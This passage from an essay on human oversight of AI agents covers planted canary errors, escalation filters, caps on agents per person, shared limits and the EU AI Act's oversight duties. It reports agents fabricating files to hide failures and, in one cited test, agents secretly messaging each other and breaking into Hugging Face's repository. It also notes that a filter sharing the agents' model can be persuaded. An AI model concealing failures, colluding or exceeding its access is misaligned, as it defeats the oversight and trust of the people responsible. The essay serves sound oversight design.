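| Decision design | The agent submits a whole unit of work for review at once | A large batch invites skimming |
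| Behavioural monitoring | Software checks whether reviews get shorter while approvals stay constant | Managers may use the records to judge staff |
| Training and exercises | Overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI | Output falls in the meantime |
| Workload and scheduling | Overseers take enforced breaks and rotate between tasks | The employer needs more people |
| Role design | The overseer gains nothing from approving the work | A developer running their own agents can't meet this condition |

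Behavioural monitoring of overseers can include canaries, which are known errors that an employer plants in agents' work to test whether the overseer catches them. A single miss is weak evidence that the overseer is tired, and two in a row are a better reason to give them a break. Suppose an alert overseer catches 80% of planted errors and a tired one catches 40%, and the overseer is equally likely to be either. The probability that they are tired is 75% after one miss and 90% after two in a row.

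Bainbridge warned against raising the rate of computer failures artificially, because operators would stop trusting the system. Canaries could have this effect if overseers never learned which errors were planted. Telling them soon after each test would avoid this loss of trust and give them feedback.

Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections to their view. One is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise, and that agents change faster than people can adjust. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these would help, but say that a tired person may not read an explanation and that a wrong one can mislead. These replies are reasonable, but they don't show that Mitchell and colleagues'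 own remedies would work for people supervising several agents.

A rule about consequential actions also requires someone or something to identify them. A person would have to look at every action to do this, so software usually has to sort the actions first.

### Software filters the work and escalates some of it

People who hold the second position accept that sorting and would give software more of it. An automated supervisor, which may itself be an AI agent, checks the agents' actions, lets most through and sends the rest to a person. It can work at the agents' speed and doesn't get bored. Foster says a good escalation policy must weigh the delay and lost attention from each interruption against the risk of letting the agent proceed alone.

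Bainbridge's paper also supports this position. She says an automatic alarm has to watch for rare faults because nobody can do so for long. But she asks who would notice if the alarm stopped working properly.

Suppose the developer's six agents take 600 actions a day, six of them dangerous. If a filter flags five of the dangerous actions and 2% of the harmless ones, the developer reviews 17 requests a day instead of 600. In Anthropic's test, people refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, a developer who reviewed all 600 requests would stop an average of 0.8 dangerous actions a day. With the filter, the developer would stop more than that by refusing over about 16% of the dangerous actions flagged. They could probably refuse a much larger share, because they would have far fewer requests to read.

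However, the developer never sees the dangerous actions that the filter misses. In this example, one goes ahead every day, and the developer can't tell from an empty queue whether the agents are behaving well or the filter is failing. If the developer also reads 20 of the 583 unflagged actions each day, they will find a missed one about once every 29 days. Planting dangerous actions for the filter to find would test it much faster, but only against dangers somebody has already thought of.

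The filter may also have the same weaknesses as the agents. If both use the same AI model, an argument that persuades an agent to delete the accounts may persuade the filter too. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures, for example by fabricating files. They recommend checking an agent's summary against the raw log of its actions, and the filter should do the same. Foster also asks how a less capable supervisor, human or machine, can oversee a more capable system.

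These objections are reasons to test a filter and vary its methods, but not good reasons to send a person everything, since a person who gets 600 requests a day will also miss dangerous actions. Comparing the two approaches requires counting all the dangerous actions missed under each, whether by the filter or the person, and this is harder with filtering.

### A limit on the number of systems per person

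An employer or regulator could limit how much work one person gets instead of filtering it. In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, Davenport (2026) writes that people can oversee only a small group of agents, "perhaps fewer than ten", and he wants to outlaw large swarms. He cites an OpenAI test of 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately. The agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then broke into Hugging Face's model repository.

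Someone checking those agents one by one might have seen nothing unusual until they acted together. With ten agents, a person has some chance of noticing an unexpected message between them. A limit on the number of agents is also easy to understand, and an inspector can check it without knowing how the agents work. But Davenport's number is a judgement that no experiment supports. A few agents with access to a payment system could also do more harm than a hundred that only read documents.

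*Attentional Considerations in Advanced Air Mobility Operations* (Sato, Politowicz and colleagues, 2022) shows how much the number of future air taxis or delivery aircraft one person can handle depends on that person's role. A pilot who controls an aircraft can handle one. Someone who sets flight paths but cannot steer might handle about 10 to 15, an estimate based on earlier studies of similar tasks. The paper gives no number for someone who only assists when highly automated aircraft need help.

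The amount of checking matters as much as the role. Suppose the developer's six agents each produce a result every 40 minutes. If each result takes 8 minutes to check, the developer has 48 minutes of checking to do every 40 minutes. If each takes 2 minutes, the total is 12. A fixed cap on the number of agents would be too high for the first kind of work or too low for the second. People could also evade the cap by running one agent with twenty subagents.

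A limit on unchecked results would adapt better to the developer's pace. For example, the agents might have to stop starting new jobs whenever three results are waiting for review, so the developer couldn't fall steadily further behind. The limit would still need a rule against approving results unread to clear the queue, and planted errors could help enforce it.

### People set goals and limits for the whole group

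The fourth position moves most of the person's work to the start. The developer tells all six agents what to achieve and what they must not do, and then deals only with exceptions. This uses attention more efficiently than repeated approvals, because one good limit can prevent the same mistake in every agent. It can also work for more agents than one person could watch.

Foster argues that limits should be enforced outside the agent, because nobody can prove that an agent that makes its own plans will never try to delete customer accounts. Developers can put a small, well-tested program between the agent and the database. This program blocks the deletion unless a recent backup exists and the developer has signed, and developers then need to verify only this program. Foster also wants software to predict what an action will use and intervene before the budget runs out, since acting afterwards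 may be too late. An agent that passes work to another should be able to pass on only part of its own permissions and budget.

Limits on individual agents don't always prevent problems across the group. If each of six agents may email 100 customers, together they may email 600, perhaps with conflicting messages, so the developer also needs a shared limit. The limits also have to work in practice. In the incident Davenport describes, the agents got out of a training exercise that was supposed to contain them.

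A more basic weakness is that people have to know in advance what they want. A rule can stop agents from deleting accounts without a backup, but it can't show that merging accounts by surname was a bad idea. Foster acknowledges that goals are often incomplete or conflicting. Someone therefore still has to check the results.

A good result doesn't always show whether the systems behaved well in producing it. Davenport mentions a group of about 10,000 OpenAI agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians can check the proof without watching the agents. But OpenAI couldn't rule out that the agents had used the private data of a researcher who was close to a solution, and no one could tell that from the proof. Only limits on access or a complete log will help prevent or detect this kind of conduct.

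The four positions are about different questions, so an employer can combine them. The developer could set shared limits, let a filter handle reversible changes, personally approve deletions, and pause the agents when unchecked results pile up. The positions conflict when a filter seems reliable and human approval is slow. Those who trust measured performance would remove the approval, while those who worry about rare, unmeasured failures would keep it and accept the delay.

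### What the EU's AI Act asks of overseers

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include systems for certain sensitive uses, such as filtering job applications, and safety components of some products that other EU laws regulate. Most ordinary coding agents don't count as high-risk, but an agent that ranks job applicants could.

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the wording of the main rule. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

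- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or not use the system at all
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state

The last condition matters because stopping can itself cause harm. An agent halted halfway through moving accounts between databases could leave some accounts in neither database. Bainbridge similarly distinguished plants that automation can simply shut down from an aircraft in flight, which a person or system has to stabilise first.

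Article 14 is stricter for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities. If each person wrongly confirmed 20% of false matches and their errors were independent, both would wrongly confirm only 4%. Their errors probably wouldn't be that independent if both people were looking at the same misleading photograph.

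According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents certain risks. The article sets no limit on how many systems one person may oversee, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. A regulator could argue that "necessary support" includes enough time, but this isn't explicit in the article.

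None of these duties applies yet. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, an amendment postponed the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for the regulated products.

Authorities will have trouble enforcing human oversight requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests can't easily establish whether oversight is effective. An inspector can confirm that a stop button exists and that staff attended a course, but neither shows that staff would catch an error when they're busy. Planting errors and checking whether staff catch them would be a more direct test.

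The AI Act's requirement to keep people aware of automation bias is weaker still, because someone who knows about the bias may have no time to check a system's work. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The number of systems per person is part of that context, and the deployer usually chooses it.

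### Who is responsible when the overseer has too much to do

Suppose the developer's six agents each request 20 approvals an hour. That leaves 30 seconds for each request, even if the developer does nothing else. One request is to delete real customers' accounts, and the developer approves it.

Blaming the developer is fair only if they had enough time and information to recognise the mistake, and the authority to refuse or slow the agents down. If a proper check took five minutes and the employer required all six agents to keep running, the developer couldn't have checked them all. The employer could have worked this out in advance from its own logs.

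If the developer chose to run six agents and could have stopped three, they created much of the overload themselves, although an employer that rewards people for how much they produce shares the blame. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing productivity targets that discourage careful review. Otherwise, people whose bonuses depend on output may benefit little from a formal right to refuse more work.

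If nobody were responsible for what an overloaded person missed, companies would have a reason to keep their overseers overloaded. Responsibility should therefore move to whoever set the load or could have reduced it. The AI Act partly works this way. Articles 14 and 26 place their duties on providers and deployers rather than on individual employees, though an employer may still discipline an employee.

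Sato and colleagues say that when people only assist highly automated aircraft, the automation is responsible for safe operation. That reasonably describes how the work is divided, but legal responsibility still has to fall on a person or, as under the proposed US drone rules, mainly on the company, because software can't compensate a customer or decide to hire more staff.

McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, argues that the person overseeing AI "needs a real job". For the developer, that would mean being able to pause the agents for an hour to read what they have done, without asking permission.
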